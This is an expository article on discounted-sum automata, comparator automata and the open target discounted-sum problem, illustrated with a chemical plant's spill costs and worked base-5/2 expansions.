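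Their own algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability and keeps lowering the guess. At stage k it assumes every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess falls below the true minimum, and the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The failure probabilities sum to a finite number, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is exactly optimal, without discounting. This happened quickly in their experiments on standard test problems, but the stage at which it happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user cannot calculate it in advance. At Plant B, the guess would first drop below one in a billion at stage 30.

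## Which questions about discounted-sum automata can a verifier answer?

For any rational discount factor, a verifier can easily check whether every run of a known system keeps to a fixed discounted limit. Questions that compare several possible runs on the same input are harder. Algorithms for them exist when the inverse of the discount factor is a whole number. For factors such as 0.9 or 0.99, the general questions were still open in September 2026.

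Dynamic programming handles the easy case. Say that a tank at the chemical plant can be sound, worn or leaking, and that every possible step has one definite cost:

- A sound tank either stays sound, at no cost, or becomes worn and loses 1 litre.
- Repairing a worn tank spills 4 litres and makes it sound again. Neglecting it costs nothing that day, but from the next day it leaks.
- A leaking tank loses 3 litres a day for ever.

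Let S, W and L be the largest discounted sums that any run can reach from the three states. At λ = 0.9,

S = max(0.9S, 1 + 0.9W)

W = max(4 + 0.9S, 0.9L)

L = 3 + 0.9L.

The verifier starts with zeros and substitutes repeatedly:

| Round | Sound | Worn | Leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 5.41 | 8.14 | 8.13 |
| Final values | 25.3 | 27 | 30 |

In the worst run from a sound tank, the tank wears and then leaks, giving a discounted sum of 25.3. A run in which the tank wears and is repaired forever has a sum of 24.2. Every run therefore stays within a limit of 26, but the worst run exceeds a limit of 25. Although the tank has infinitely many possible runs, the verifier has to compute only one number per state, because the worst continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the tank reached it.

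### Several runs on one input

Now suppose the plant receives either acid or alkali each day and must commit on day 0 to one of two treatment lines. Line 1 spills 2 litres on each acid day and nothing on alkali days, and line 2 does the reverse. A regulator asks whether, for every sequence of deliveries, at least one of the lines would have kept its discounted sum within a limit of 11. At λ = 0.9 the answer is yes, because the two lines' discounted sums always add up to 20, so the smaller is never more than 10. The method used for the tank would not show this, because it finds only that the worst run has a discounted sum of 20 and the best has 0.

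The plant is a nondeterministic automaton with two runs on each input, and its value is the lower of the two. The regulator wants to know whether this value stays below a threshold on every input, a property called *universality*. This holds if every input has at least one run below the threshold. If the value were instead the highest among the runs, every run would have to be below the threshold, and dynamic programming could check this. A verifier can therefore easily check a fixed limit by treating each branch as something the plant might do.

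Universality also assumes hindsight. *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* explains that an automaton's choices can depend on the entire input, including the part still to come, whereas a player in a game can use only past events. A plant that committed to line 1 and then received only acid would reach 20. To find out what a policy can guarantee without foresight, the regulator would need to solve a discounted game. Boker and Henzinger note that an optimal strategy for such a game is always computable.

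*Inclusion* is the problem of deciding whether one automaton's value is at most another's on every input. Bansal (2020), in *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning*, derives it from ordinary verification, in which a system satisfies a property if the property allows everything the system can do. If an execution has value 1 in the system or the property when it belongs there and 0 when it doesn't, the system satisfies the property when no execution has a higher value in the system than in the property. Inclusion also allows values other than 0 and 1. A verifier could use it to check, for example, whether a new plant would ever spill more than the old one on the same deliveries.

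Inclusion is still difficult when we take the highest value. For each run of the new plant, the verifier has to find a run of the old plant on the same deliveries whose value is at least as high, so the branching in the old plant causes the same difficulty as the two treatment lines.

A third question, *exact value*, is whether some input has a value of exactly t. It matters when a specification distinguishes "below 10" from "at most 10".

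### Turning many runs into one

A deterministic equivalent of an automaton would make universality and inclusion easy to check, because each input would have only one run. Boker and Henzinger build one by recording a gap for each state. The gap is the difference between the lowest value of any run to that state and the lowest value of any run so far, multiplied by d at every step. If a gap becomes too large for any continuation to close, the construction drops the state.

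For the treatment lines, let g be how far line 1 is behind line 2, so g is negative when line 2 is behind. An acid delivery changes g to d(g + 2), and an alkali delivery changes it to d(g − 2).

At d = 2, line 1 can save at most 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 in future. If the first delivery is acid, line 1's gap is already 4, so it can at best tie with line 2. The deterministic machine can then choose line 2 on the first day and stop tracking line 1.

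At d = 3/2, possible future savings come to 6, and both lines can stay in contention. If the deliveries are acid, alkali, alkali, acid and alkali, the gaps are

3, 3/2, −3/4, 15/8, −3/16.

The denominator doubles with each delivery after the first, so a sequence that keeps the lines close never produces the same gap twice. The later deliveries that would change which line is cheaper differ for each gap, so each gap needs its own state, and no finite deterministic machine has enough states.

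If d and the weights are integers, multiplying by d never introduces a fraction. All the gaps are then integers within a fixed range, so there are finitely many. Boker and Henzinger prove that every complete automaton (one that never gets stuck) has a deterministic equivalent if d is an integer. They also show that for every rational d that is not an integer, some automaton has no deterministic equivalent.

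The deterministic machine can need up to mⁿ states, where n is the number of states in the original automaton and m is the largest difference between its whole-number weights. For ten states and weights from 0 to 100, that is 10²⁰ states. Some exponential growth in n is unavoidable.

Integer factors also make it possible to combine automata. If two automata measure two pollutants, a specification may need the larger of the two values on each input. With an integer d, some automaton always computes that maximum. Boker and Henzinger show that this can fail for non-integer d, giving two deterministic automata whose maximum no discounted-sum automaton can compute, even a nondeterministic one.

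Automata that can get stuck may have no deterministic equivalent even when d is an integer. The example in *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* can be restated as a choice between renting and buying. The plant can hire a tanker for 2 a day, or pay 3 once for an open basin that costs nothing afterwards but cannot handle a storm. The input is a series of dry days that may end in a storm.

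At d = 3, hiring costs 2 + 2/3 + 2/9 + …, which stays below 3, so a machine can ignore the basin. At d = 2, the cost of hiring approaches 4, so buying on day 0 is cheaper over a long dry spell. But a storm would rule the basin out, so a deterministic machine has to track both options, and the scaled difference between their costs grows without bound. The paper gives an algorithm that decides, for any integer d, whether an automaton has a deterministic equivalent.

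### Machines that compare a sum with a limit

*Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification* (Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi, 2018) separates the arithmetic from the system under study. Its comparator automaton reads two sequences of numbers together and accepts if the discounted sum of the first has a given relation to that of the second, such as "at most". A simpler version compares one sequence with a fixed threshold, and its states can be the remaining allowances.

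Here is a complete comparator for d = 2, a limit of 3/2, and daily costs of 0, 1 or 2 litres. If the allowance is g before a cost of a, it is 2(g − a) afterwards. Once the allowance reaches 4, no future costs can break the limit, because their discounted total is at most 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4.

| Allowance now | After cost 0 | After cost 1 | After cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 3 | 1 | limit broken |
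| 3 | safe for ever | safe for ever | 2 |
| 2 | safe for ever | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | limit broken |
| 0 | 0 | limit broken | limit broken |

These five allowances and the two final verdicts make seven states. A verifier can run the machine alongside any finite model of the plant and search for a path to "limit broken" without further arithmetic. At d = 3/2, daily costs of 1, 0, 1 and 0 would give allowances of 3/4, 9/8, 3/16 and 9/32, and the denominators would keep growing.

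Bansal and colleagues prove that the discounted-sum comparator has finitely many states exactly when d is an integer. The same condition determines whether a comparator exists for every rational threshold. For integer d, their method also shows that inclusion is PSPACE-complete, so it can be decided with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the automata, although the running time may grow exponentially. The best earlier algorithm had an exponential bound.

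When d is not an integer, some thresholds still allow a finite comparator. If costs cannot be negative, the comparator for a threshold of zero needs only two states at any discount factor, one for runs whose costs so far are all zero and one for all other runs. Bertrand and colleagues describe it as an open question which rational thresholds work in general for a non-integer d.

Categorizer automata, introduced in August 2026, handle several thresholds together. For example, a regulator might class a discounted total as minor up to 1 litre, moderate up to 5, serious up to 15 and severe above that. Running a separate comparator for each boundary multiplies the number of states, so ten comparators with 20 states each would give 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion.

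Bertrand and colleagues avoid this because the allowances for different thresholds move apart. The allowances for 1 and 5 litres start 4 apart, and at d = 2 the distance doubles each day, reaching 32 after three days. If the plant can spill at most 10 litres a day, its future discounted cost lies between 0 and 20. By then, at most one of the two limits can still be undecided. After a short opening phase, the machine needs to remember only one allowance and the threshold it belongs to. The number of states is proportional to

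n × μ × q × (1 + log_d(μq)),

where n is the number of classes, μ the largest weight and q the largest denominator among the thresholds. Categorizer automata exist for every rational set of thresholds exactly when d is an integer.

They are useful for judging policies by the chance of breaking a limit. Suppose one policy always has a discounted cost of 9, while another has a 90% chance of costing 0 and a 10% chance of costing 50. The second has the lower average, 5, but breaks a limit of 10 in one run out of ten. To minimise the chance of a breach, a policy may have to act differently in the same situation depending on how much of the limit it has used. Ordinary dynamic programming on the plant's states doesn't track this, but the categorizer does. For integer d and a score that is constant within each class, Bertrand and colleagues compute an exactly optimal policy with finite memory. If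 the score also varies smoothly within a class, they compute one within any chosen ε of the optimum.

### Whole-number factors discount steeply

Because d must exceed 1, all these results for integer d apply only when λ is 1/2 or less, so a cost loses at least half its weight at every step. At λ = 1/2, the limit of 10 permits the 1,000-litre spill from day 7 onwards, compared with day 44 at λ = 0.9. A limit of one death permits the death of eight billion people from step 33 onwards, compared with step 2,269 at λ = 0.99.

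Reinforcement learning usually uses discount factors close to 1, which make the arithmetic much less convenient. If λ is 0.99, d is 100/99. An allowance that starts at 10 becomes 1000/99 after one clean step, and after ten steps its denominator has 20 digits.

A designer can get some of the convenience back by discounting in blocks. Since 0.99⁶⁹ is almost exactly one half, the weights can stay constant for 69 days and then halve, instead of falling by 1% a day. The allowance falls by each day's spill and doubles every 69th day, so its denominator never grows. If the plant spills whole litres and at most 1,000 a day, a comparator needs up to about 9.5 million states. The block weights are never lower than 0.99ⁿ, so a run that meets the block limit also meets the original one. But the block limit still permits any fixed harm that comes late enough.

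### Decidable, undecidable and open

Two papers settle several cases beyond a single integer discount factor. *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) studies automata whose factors differ. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025, a corrected version of a 2015 paper) covers functional automata, in which all accepting runs on the same input have the same value. In the table, N is a nondeterministic automaton that takes the lowest value among its runs, and D is a deterministic automaton.

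| Automata | Question | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one rational d | Universality, inclusion | Decidable in polynomial time | Boker and Henzinger, 2014 |
| Nondeterministic, one integer d | Universality, inclusion, exact value | Decidable in polynomial space | *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* |
| Two nondeterministic automata with different integer d | Inclusion | Decidable | Boker and Hefetz |
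| Several integer factors in one automaton, fixed by the events so far | Universality, inclusion, exact value | Decidable in polynomial space | *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* |
| Several integer factors in one automaton, chosen freely | Inclusion | Undecidable | Boker and Hefetz |
| N and D, each with any rational d | Is N equal to D, at least D, or above D on every input? | Decidable | Boker and Hefetz |
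| Functional, finite inputs, one rational d | Universality, inclusion, exact value | Decidable in polynomial space | Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025 |
| Nondeterministic, one non-integer d | Universality, inclusion | Open | Boker and Hefetz |
| Nondeterministic, integer d, may get stuck | Does a deterministic equivalent exist? | Decidable in exponential space | *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* |
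| Nondeterministic, non-integer d | Does a deterministic equivalent exist? | Open | *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* |

A verifier can compare two automata with different integer factors because one set of weights soon becomes much larger than the other. With factors of 2 and 3, a cost at step 20 weighs about 3,300 times as much in the first automaton as in the second. After some step, savings in the second can't make up for a single poor move in the first. Boker and Hefetz follow both automata up to that step and then optimise the first before the second.

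An automaton with several discount factors can assign a run a value that doesn't depend on the order of its steps. This happens when every transition with factor d has weight (d−1)/d. A step with factor 5 followed by one with factor 4 then has the value 4/5 + (3/4)/5 = 0.95, and the reverse order gives 3/4 + (4/5)/4 = 0.95. In general, the total is 1 − 1/P, where P is the product of all the factors, which is the same in any order.

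Boker and Hefetz use different discount factors to make automata count. One automaton applies a factor of 5 whenever a counter goes up and 4 whenever it goes down, while a competing run swaps the two. If the counter has gone up and down equally often, both products are equal. If it has gone up more often, the competing run has the smaller product and so the lower value, which shows that the counter isn't at zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. Discounting normally keeps late events from mattering much, and inclusion becomes undecidable when the automata can avoid that effect.

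Discount factors that change cause no problem when the events read so far determine them, as with an interest rate that depends on the date. Every run on the same input then has the same factor at each step.

The result for N and D can be used to compare a new plant cautiously with a reference plant. Reversing the signs of all the weights turns "N is at least D" into the requirement that every run of the new plant cost no more than the reference plant on the same deliveries. An algorithm can decide whether this holds if the reference is deterministic and the discount factors are rational, even if the two plants use different factors. The opposite direction includes universality as a special case, because D can give every input the same value.

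For functional automata, earlier algorithms could already decide quickly whether all values are at most a given threshold, and the exact-value result makes it possible to decide whether they are all below it. For example, all values are below 10 if they are all at most 10 and none is exactly 10. The proof doesn't extend to nondeterministic automata in general, since a run with a value of exactly 10 doesn't establish the automaton's value if another run on the same input has a lower value.

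An algorithm for strict universality on infinite inputs would also solve the target discounted-sum problem, which asks whether some infinite sequence of permitted weights has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given target. That problem was still open in September 2026, according to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026).

### Approximate answers

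A regulator who sets a limit of 10 litres will rarely care about a hundredth of a litre. A verifier that computes values to within 0.01 litres and accepts only results of 9.99 or less never certifies a system that breaks the limit. It may reject a system whose true value is 9.995, but that is a minor drawback compared with having to solve the open problems.

Boker and Henzinger show that every discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic approximation to any desired precision. The direct method is to follow all inputs until later costs no longer matter. At λ = 0.99, with costs of at most 1 per step and a precision of 0.01, that takes 917 steps, and two possible events at each step give 2⁹¹⁷ inputs. Their better method rounds the gaps to a fixed resolution, so only finitely many remain. The rounding errors don't build up, because discounting shrinks them. The number of states can still grow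 exponentially with the number in the original automaton and with the number of binary digits of precision, and Boker and Henzinger prove that no method can avoid this.

For inclusion with d between 1 and 2, which covers both 0.9 and 0.99, Bansal gives an anytime algorithm, which can stop early with an approximate answer and improve it given more time. It uses one approximation from below and one from above.

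Exact ties also cause trouble when a verifier estimates probabilities. Once a policy is fixed, the verifier can estimate its chance of exceeding the limit by looking at the first n steps and bounding the rest. But a run whose discounted sum exactly equals the limit, such as a leak of one litre a day at λ = 0.9 under a limit of 10, stays undecided however large n is. If such runs have a probability of 30%, the upper and lower estimates stay at least 30 percentage points apart. Bertrand and colleagues compute the probability of an exact tie separately, for any rational discount factor, and subtract it, so the verifier can reach any precision by increasing n.

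A monitor observes a live system without a model of it. In *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that must decide, for each day in turn, whether the discounted sum centred on that day lies within a target range. They prove that no monitor with finite memory can always give exact verdicts, because however long it waits, some sequence of costs leaves the verdict undecided.

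If the monitor is allowed a tolerance, its waiting time is bounded. For sums that run only forward in time, with λ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1, waiting about 900 days reduces the uncertainty to 0.01. During that time the monitor may have to keep a separate running total for each day still awaiting a verdict. Cano and colleagues show that no encoding needs fewer totals in the worst case.

### Discounted "always" and "eventually"

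Discounted specifications can also be written in temporal logic. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman extended linear temporal logic in 2014 with a choice of discounting functions, and *Discounting in Strategy Logic* uses the same kind of function for systems of several agents. A discounting function never increases and tends to zero. It can be geometric, such as 0.9ⁱ, or fall more slowly, such as 1/(i+1).

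Comparing one discounted "eventually" or "always" with a threshold requires only a finite check. Under the geometric function, the requirement "the drums never leak" has the value 1 − 0.9ⁱ if the first leak comes on day i. If the value must be at least 0.999, a leak breaks the specification only when 0.9ⁱ is above 0.001, that is, up to day 65. The verifier can therefore replace the formula with "no leak on days 0 to 65" and use standard methods without discounting.

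With 1/(i+1), the same threshold covers days 0 to 998, so it forbids the drums that rust through on day 100 but permits drums that last until day 999.

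## What is the target discounted-sum problem, and why is it hard?

The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of permitted costs has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number. Boker, Henzinger and Otop published the first analysis of it in 2015 and a corrected version in November 2025. They credit the question to Jean-François Raskin, who came across it while studying discounted-sum automata. In its basic form there are two permitted costs, a and b, and the discount factor and the target are rational numbers.

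Suppose the chemical plant spills either 1 litre or 3 litres every day, and λ is 2/5. The discounted sum lies between 5/3, for 1 litre every day, and 5, for 3 litres every day. Alternating between 3 litres and 1 litre, starting with 3, gives exactly 85/21, or about 4.048. No sequence gives exactly 25/6, or about 4.167, although some come within a hundred-thousandth of a litre. Nobody knows a method that can always determine, for any daily amounts, λ and target, whether some sequence gives exactly the target.

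### Writing a number in base 5/2

Any question with two costs can be turned into one with costs 0 and 1. The plant spills at least 1 litre a day, which contributes 5/3 whatever else happens, so to reach 25/6 the extra spills must contribute 5/2. Each extra spill is 2 litres. Dividing by 2 leaves the question of whether days that count 1 and days that count 0 can have a discounted sum of 5/4. In general, the new target is

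(t − a/(1−λ)) / (b − a).

Boker, Henzinger and Otop also shift the sum by one step, so that the first day has weight λ instead of 1. This multiplies the target by λ, and 5/4 becomes 1/2. The task is now to choose digits x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each 0 or 1, such that

x₁(2/5) + x₂(2/5)² + x₃(2/5)³ + … = 1/2.

A discounted sum works like decimal notation, where the places after the point are worth a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth. With a discount factor λ of 2/5, the places are worth 2/5, 4/25 and 8/125, so "0.101" means 2/5 + 8/125 = 58/125. The base is 5/2, the inverse of the discount factor. The target problem is to decide whether a number can be written in base 1/λ with only the digits 0 and 1.

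Alfréd Rényi introduced expansions in non-integer bases in 1957. In base 5/2, the digits 0, 1 and 2 are enough to write every number. The target discounted-sum problem is hard in this base because it allows only the digits 0 and 1.

A greedy procedure finds the digits from left to right. It tracks a gap, the part of the target still to be made up, which starts at the target itself. At each place, the procedure rescales the gap by multiplying it by 5/2. If the result is at least 1, it writes a 1 and subtracts 1. Otherwise it writes a 0. It stops if the new gap is above 2/3, because even a 1 in every later place would add up to only 2/3.

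For 10/21, the procedure takes two steps:

- 10/21 × 5/2 = 25/21, so write 1, which leaves a gap of 4/21.
- 4/21 × 5/2 = 10/21, so write 0, which leaves a gap of 10/21.

The gap has returned to its starting value, so the digits repeat forever as 0.101010… For the plant, this means alternating between 3 litres and 1 litre, which gives a discounted sum of 85/21.

For 1/2, the procedure runs longer:

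| Place | Gap × 5/2 | Digit | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2500 | 1 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.6250 | 0 | 0.6250 |
| 3 | 1.5625 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 1.4063 | 1 | 0.4063 |
| 5 | 1.0156 | 1 | 0.0156 |
| 6 | 0.0391 | 0 | 0.0391 |
| 7 | 0.0977 | 0 | 0.0977 |
| 8 | 0.2441 | 0 | 0.2441 |
| 9 | 0.6104 | 0 | 0.6104 |
| 10 | 1.5259 | 1 | 0.5259 |
| 11 | 1.3147 | 1 | 0.3147 |
| 12 | 0.7867 | 0 | 0.7867 |

At the twelfth place, a 1 would overshoot the target, and a 0 leaves a gap of 0.787, which is more than the 2/3 that later places can add. A different choice earlier would not have helped, because replacing any 1 with a 0 would have left a gap of at least 1 at that place. In any base above 2, at most one digit can work at each place, so a number has at most one expansion in 0s and 1s, and in this base 1/2 has none. The plant's nearest possible totals are about 0.00001 litres below 25/6 and 0.00002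 litres above it.

### A search that might never end

The search for 1/2 fails and the search for 10/21 returns to an earlier gap, but a search could also go on forever without failing or repeating a gap. The target would then have a solution, because the endless string of digits adds up to it, but no finite amount of searching would show this, since the search might still fail later. The procedure therefore eventually identifies every target that has no solution, but it doesn't confirm every target that has one.

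Sometimes it is clear from the start that a search will never repeat. The gaps for 1/2, written as fractions, begin

1/2, 1/4, 5/8, 9/16, 13/32, 1/64.

Every numerator is odd, so the division by 2 at each step never cancels and the denominator doubles each time. No gap can therefore occur twice, so the search had to either fail or run forever. It failed after twelve places. For 10/21, by contrast, the numerators 10 and 4 are even, so the denominator stays at 21.

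Boker, Henzinger and Otop do not know whether a search in base 5/2 that starts from a rational number can continue forever without repeating. If it cannot, the greedy procedure always stops, and the problem is solved for λ = 2/5.

An endless search must in any case be very unusual. A gap between 4/15 and 2/5 ends the search at the next place, because it is too large for a 0 and too small for a 1. These gaps make up the middle fifth of the range from 0 to 2/3, so a target picked at random from that range has an 80% chance of getting past the first place, an 11% chance of getting past ten and about one chance in five billion of getting past a hundred. A computer could therefore settle almost any target within moments. But the rational numbers have a total length of zero on the number line, so an argument about random targets cannot rule out a rational target whose search never ends.

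In base 5/2, almost every real number has no expansion that uses only the digits 0 and 1. More digits would change this. *Digit expansions in rational and algebraic basis* (2025) describes a number system that uses the digits 0 to 4 for this base, and almost every real number has exactly one expansion in it.

Some endless patterns cannot represent a fraction. Suppose a string of digits whose 1s stand only at places 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on represented a fraction with denominator b. The gap after n places would have a denominator of at most b × 2ⁿ, so it would be either zero or at least 1/(b × 2ⁿ). Each 0 multiplies the gap by 5/2, so another 1 would have to appear within about n + log₂ b places. But after a 1 at place n, the next 1 is 2n places away, which is eventually too far, so the number is irrational. Boker, Henzinger and Otop prove a similar bound on long runs of 1s. Little is known about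 patterns between these sparse ones and repeating ones. Nikita Sidorov, who studies such expansions, told Boker, Henzinger and Otop that people consider expansions in bases like 3/2 "virtually impossible to work with", and that almost nothing is known about, for example, 2/5 in base 3/2.

### The cases with an answer

The argument about denominators gives a way to decide whether a target has a solution that eventually repeats. Suppose the base is p/q in lowest terms and above 2, and the target has denominator b. As long as q divides the numerator of every gap, the denominator never grows. Only b non-negative fractions below 1 can be written with denominator b, so within b steps the search must fail, repeat or reach a numerator that q does not divide. If it reaches such a numerator, it can never repeat. For the target 10/21, this takes at most 21 steps.

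If λ is 1/n for a whole number n, the base is n. Every rational number has a repeating expansion in a whole-number base, just as 1/3 does in decimals, so the search cannot go on forever without repeating. For example, when λ = 1/3, the target 1/8 is 0.010101… in base 3 and has a solution, but 1/4 is 0.020202… and has none.

The problem is also decidable for finite sequences, since a sequence that stops is equivalent to one that continues with zeros forever. This result settles the exact-value question for functional automata on finite inputs.

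The answer is always yes when λ is at least 1/2, the two costs can come in any order, and the target lies between the smallest and largest possible sums. The base is at most 2, and 1s in all the later places add up to at least 1, so the greedy procedure never fails. It may run forever without repeating, but this doesn't matter because the answer is already known. At λ = 0.9, a plant that spills either nothing or 1 litre each day can reach any total from 0 to 10.

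With more than two costs, Boker, Henzinger and Otop give an exact condition for every target in the range to be reachable. No two neighbouring costs may be further apart than

(highest cost − lowest cost) × λ/(1−λ),

which is the most by which all later days together can change the total. If the plant at λ = 2/5 could also spill 5 litres on some days, neighbouring costs would be 2 apart and later days could make a difference of 2.67. It could then reach 25/6 exactly.

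These results may suggest that the problem disappears at the discount factors people use in practice, which are close to 1. But they assume that the system can choose any permitted cost on any day, and a single restriction can bring the difficulty back. Take λ = 2/3 with costs 0 and 1, where every target from 0 to 3 is reachable, and add the rule that nothing may spill on odd-numbered days. The discounted sum becomes

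x₀ + (4/9)x₂ + (4/9)²x₄ + …

This is the same problem with a discount factor of 4/9, which is below 1/2 and is not 1/n.

In the same way, a plant at λ = 0.9 that may flush its tank only once a week has an effective factor of 0.9⁷, or 0.478. At λ = 0.99, a flush every 69 days is enough to bring the factor just below 1/2. An automaton can impose a weekly schedule with only a few states, so the hard cases also arise when discounting is less steep.

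### From a target to a pair of treatment lines

Boker, Henzinger and Otop use an automaton with only two states to show that an algorithm for strict universality would solve the target problem.

Take λ = 2/5, costs 0 and 1, and a target of 5/4, which is the plant's question about 25/6 after the subtraction and division. A steady cost of 3/4 a day has a discounted sum of exactly 5/4. Subtract 3/4 from every day's cost, so that a clean day counts as −3/4 and a spill as 1/4. A sequence then hits the target exactly when its adjusted sum is 0. The automaton chooses one of its two states at the start and stays there for ever, with these weights:

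| Event | Weight in state 1 | Weight in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean day | −3/4 | 3/4 |
| Spill | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The weights in state 2 are the negatives of those in state 1, so if one run has the value v, the other has −v, and the lower of the two is negative unless v is 0. The automaton's value is therefore below 0 on every input if and only if no sequence of clean days and spills hits the target. The search for 1/2 found no such sequence, so this automaton passes the test. If the target were 25/21, which becomes 10/21 after the shift, alternating spills and clean days would give both runs the value 0, and the automaton would fail.

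Adding 3/4 back to every weight turns the automaton into a pair of treatment lines like those for acid and alkali. Line 1 spills 1 litre on an acid day and nothing on an alkali day. Line 2 spills half a litre on an acid day and 1.5 litres on an alkali day. Their discounted sums always add up to 2.5. Suppose a regulator asks whether, for every sequence of deliveries, at least one line has a discounted sum *at or below* 1.25. The answer is yes, because the two sums can't both be above 1.25. If the regulator asks for a sum *below* 1.25 instead, the answer depends on whether some sequence splits the total exactly in half, and finding out took twelve places of the expansion.

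So if the target problem is undecidable, universality and inclusion on infinite inputs are undecidable too. A solution to the target problem would not settle universality completely, but it would help with particular thresholds. When a target has no solution, there is a fixed number of steps after which every sequence of permitted weights is certain to end up either above or below the target. With weights 0 and 1, λ = 2/5 and a threshold of 5/4, 12 steps are enough. A verifier can therefore check any automaton with those weights and that threshold by trying all inputs of length 12, of which there are 4,096 if there are two possible events.

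### Related problems

The greedy procedure is a piecewise affine map, a rule that multiplies a number by one constant and adds another, where the constants depend on which interval the number lies in. The reachability problem for such maps is to decide whether repeatedly applying the rule to one point ever produces another given point. No algorithm can decide this in general when the points have two or more coordinates. With one coordinate, Boker, Henzinger and Otop say the problem is open even for maps with two pieces, and *Non-Definability of Reachability in Büchi Arithmetic* (2026), which studies relatives of the Collatz problem, places these maps at the boundary of decidability. Boker, Henzinger and Otop add a few pieces to the greedy map so that every failed search ends at the number 1. Therefore, if the target problem is undecidable, so is reachability for one-coordinate maps.

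The problem also has a geometric form. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. This process corresponds to base 3, which makes it easy to tell whether a fraction belongs to the set. Removing middle fifths instead corresponds to base 5/2. The fraction 3/4 belongs to the Cantor set, but the middle-fifth process removes it in the twelfth round, for the same reason that the search for 1/2 fails at the twelfth place. The middle-fifth process never removes 5/7, which corresponds to 10/21.

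Some questions about policies and strategies are also at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem. Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (academic year 2024–2025), shows this for the question of whether a multiplayer game with discounted payoffs has an equilibrium that keeps each player's payoff within given bounds. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) lists several more such questions from the theory of Markov decision processes. One is whether a policy can meet several thresholds on discounted totals, each with its own required probability, which is a natural form for a safety requirement.

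Bertrand and colleagues still described the target problem as open in September 2026, and no solution seems to have appeared by early December. That could change quickly, because AI models can now solve some open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, and 63% of those results were full solutions (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

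### When chance chooses the costs

The problem becomes solvable if we ask how likely the discounted sum is to equal t exactly, instead of whether it can. Bertrand and colleagues study a Markov chain, a model that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities and has a number attached to each move. They prove that this probability is always rational and give an algorithm that computes it for any rational discount factor.

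The algorithm can ignore the sequences that make the original problem hard. At each step of a run that hits the target, the remaining sum is the discounted sum still to come, measured from that step. If the run eventually repeats, the remaining sum takes only finitely many values. Bertrand and colleagues prove that in a finite Markov chain, the runs that hit the target with infinitely many different remaining sums have total probability zero.

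The proof concerns a group of states that the chain can never leave and in which it can reach any state from any other. Suppose a starting state in the group and a target together give the highest probability of an exact hit, and that this probability is above zero. The hit probability before a move is the average of the hit probabilities after it. None of these can exceed the maximum, so they all equal it. An exact hit therefore remains possible however the run continues.

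Now suppose that some run from the same state had a different total. After n steps along that run, the remaining sum needed for a hit would differ from the run's own remaining sum by the original difference divided by λⁿ. This gap grows without limit as n increases, but the sums of two runs with bounded costs can differ only by a bounded amount. So every run from that state has the same total.

A positive chance of an exact hit therefore means that the chain can reach a state from which all runs have the same discounted sum. Chance may still affect the order of the amounts being summed. Suppose that λ is 2/3 and that in every two-day period the plant spills either 2 litres on the first day and nothing on the second, or nothing on the first day and 3 litres on the second. Discounted to the start of the period, both options come to 2 litres, so every run has a discounted sum of 3.6 litres.

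If the discount factor is 0.9, the limit is 10 and all costs are whole litres, a short calculation with fractions gives every eventually repeating run that hits the limit exactly. In these runs, the plant either leaks 1 litre a day forever, or leaks 1 litre a day for some number of days (possibly none), then spills 10 litres at once and nothing afterwards. Runs that never settle into a repeating pattern can also have a discounted total of exactly 10. For example, after a first day of 2 litres, the remaining allowance is 80/9, and some non-repeating sequence of 0-litre and 1-litre days uses it up exactly. In a finite Markov chain, however, all these non-repeating runs together have probability zero.

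The algorithm tracks the remaining sum with a finite automaton. For this limit and daily amounts of up to 1,000 litres, the automaton needs 90,001 states, one for each multiple of a ninth of a litre from 0 to 10,000 litres, plus a separate state for failure.

A verifier has to subtract this probability when it uses the first n days of a run to estimate the chance of breaking a limit. Without the correction, the verifier could never certify that a policy with a 2% chance of breaking the limit and a 30% chance of an exact tie meets a requirement of at most 5%.

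Bertrand and colleagues also give a fast test for whether any exact total has positive probability. The test searches for a state, in a group of states that the chain can reach but never leave, where the smallest and largest possible discounted sums are equal. If none exists, examining longer and longer stretches of the run gives the answer without any correction.

### A policy that would need infinite memory

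When a policy chooses the costs, the difficulty returns. Bertrand and colleagues describe a system with one state, in which the policy spends either 0 or 1 at each step and tries to make the discounted sum exactly 3/2 at λ = 2/3. Since λ is above 1/2, some sequence does this. The greedy choices begin 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and the remaining allowances begin

3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32, 27/64.

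All the numerators are odd, and the denominator doubles at every step whatever the policy does, so the allowance never takes the same value twice. A policy with finite memory eventually can no longer track its value. Bertrand and colleagues prove that no such policy, even a randomized one, has any chance of hitting 3/2. A policy with infinite memory can follow the right sequence and succeed with certainty.

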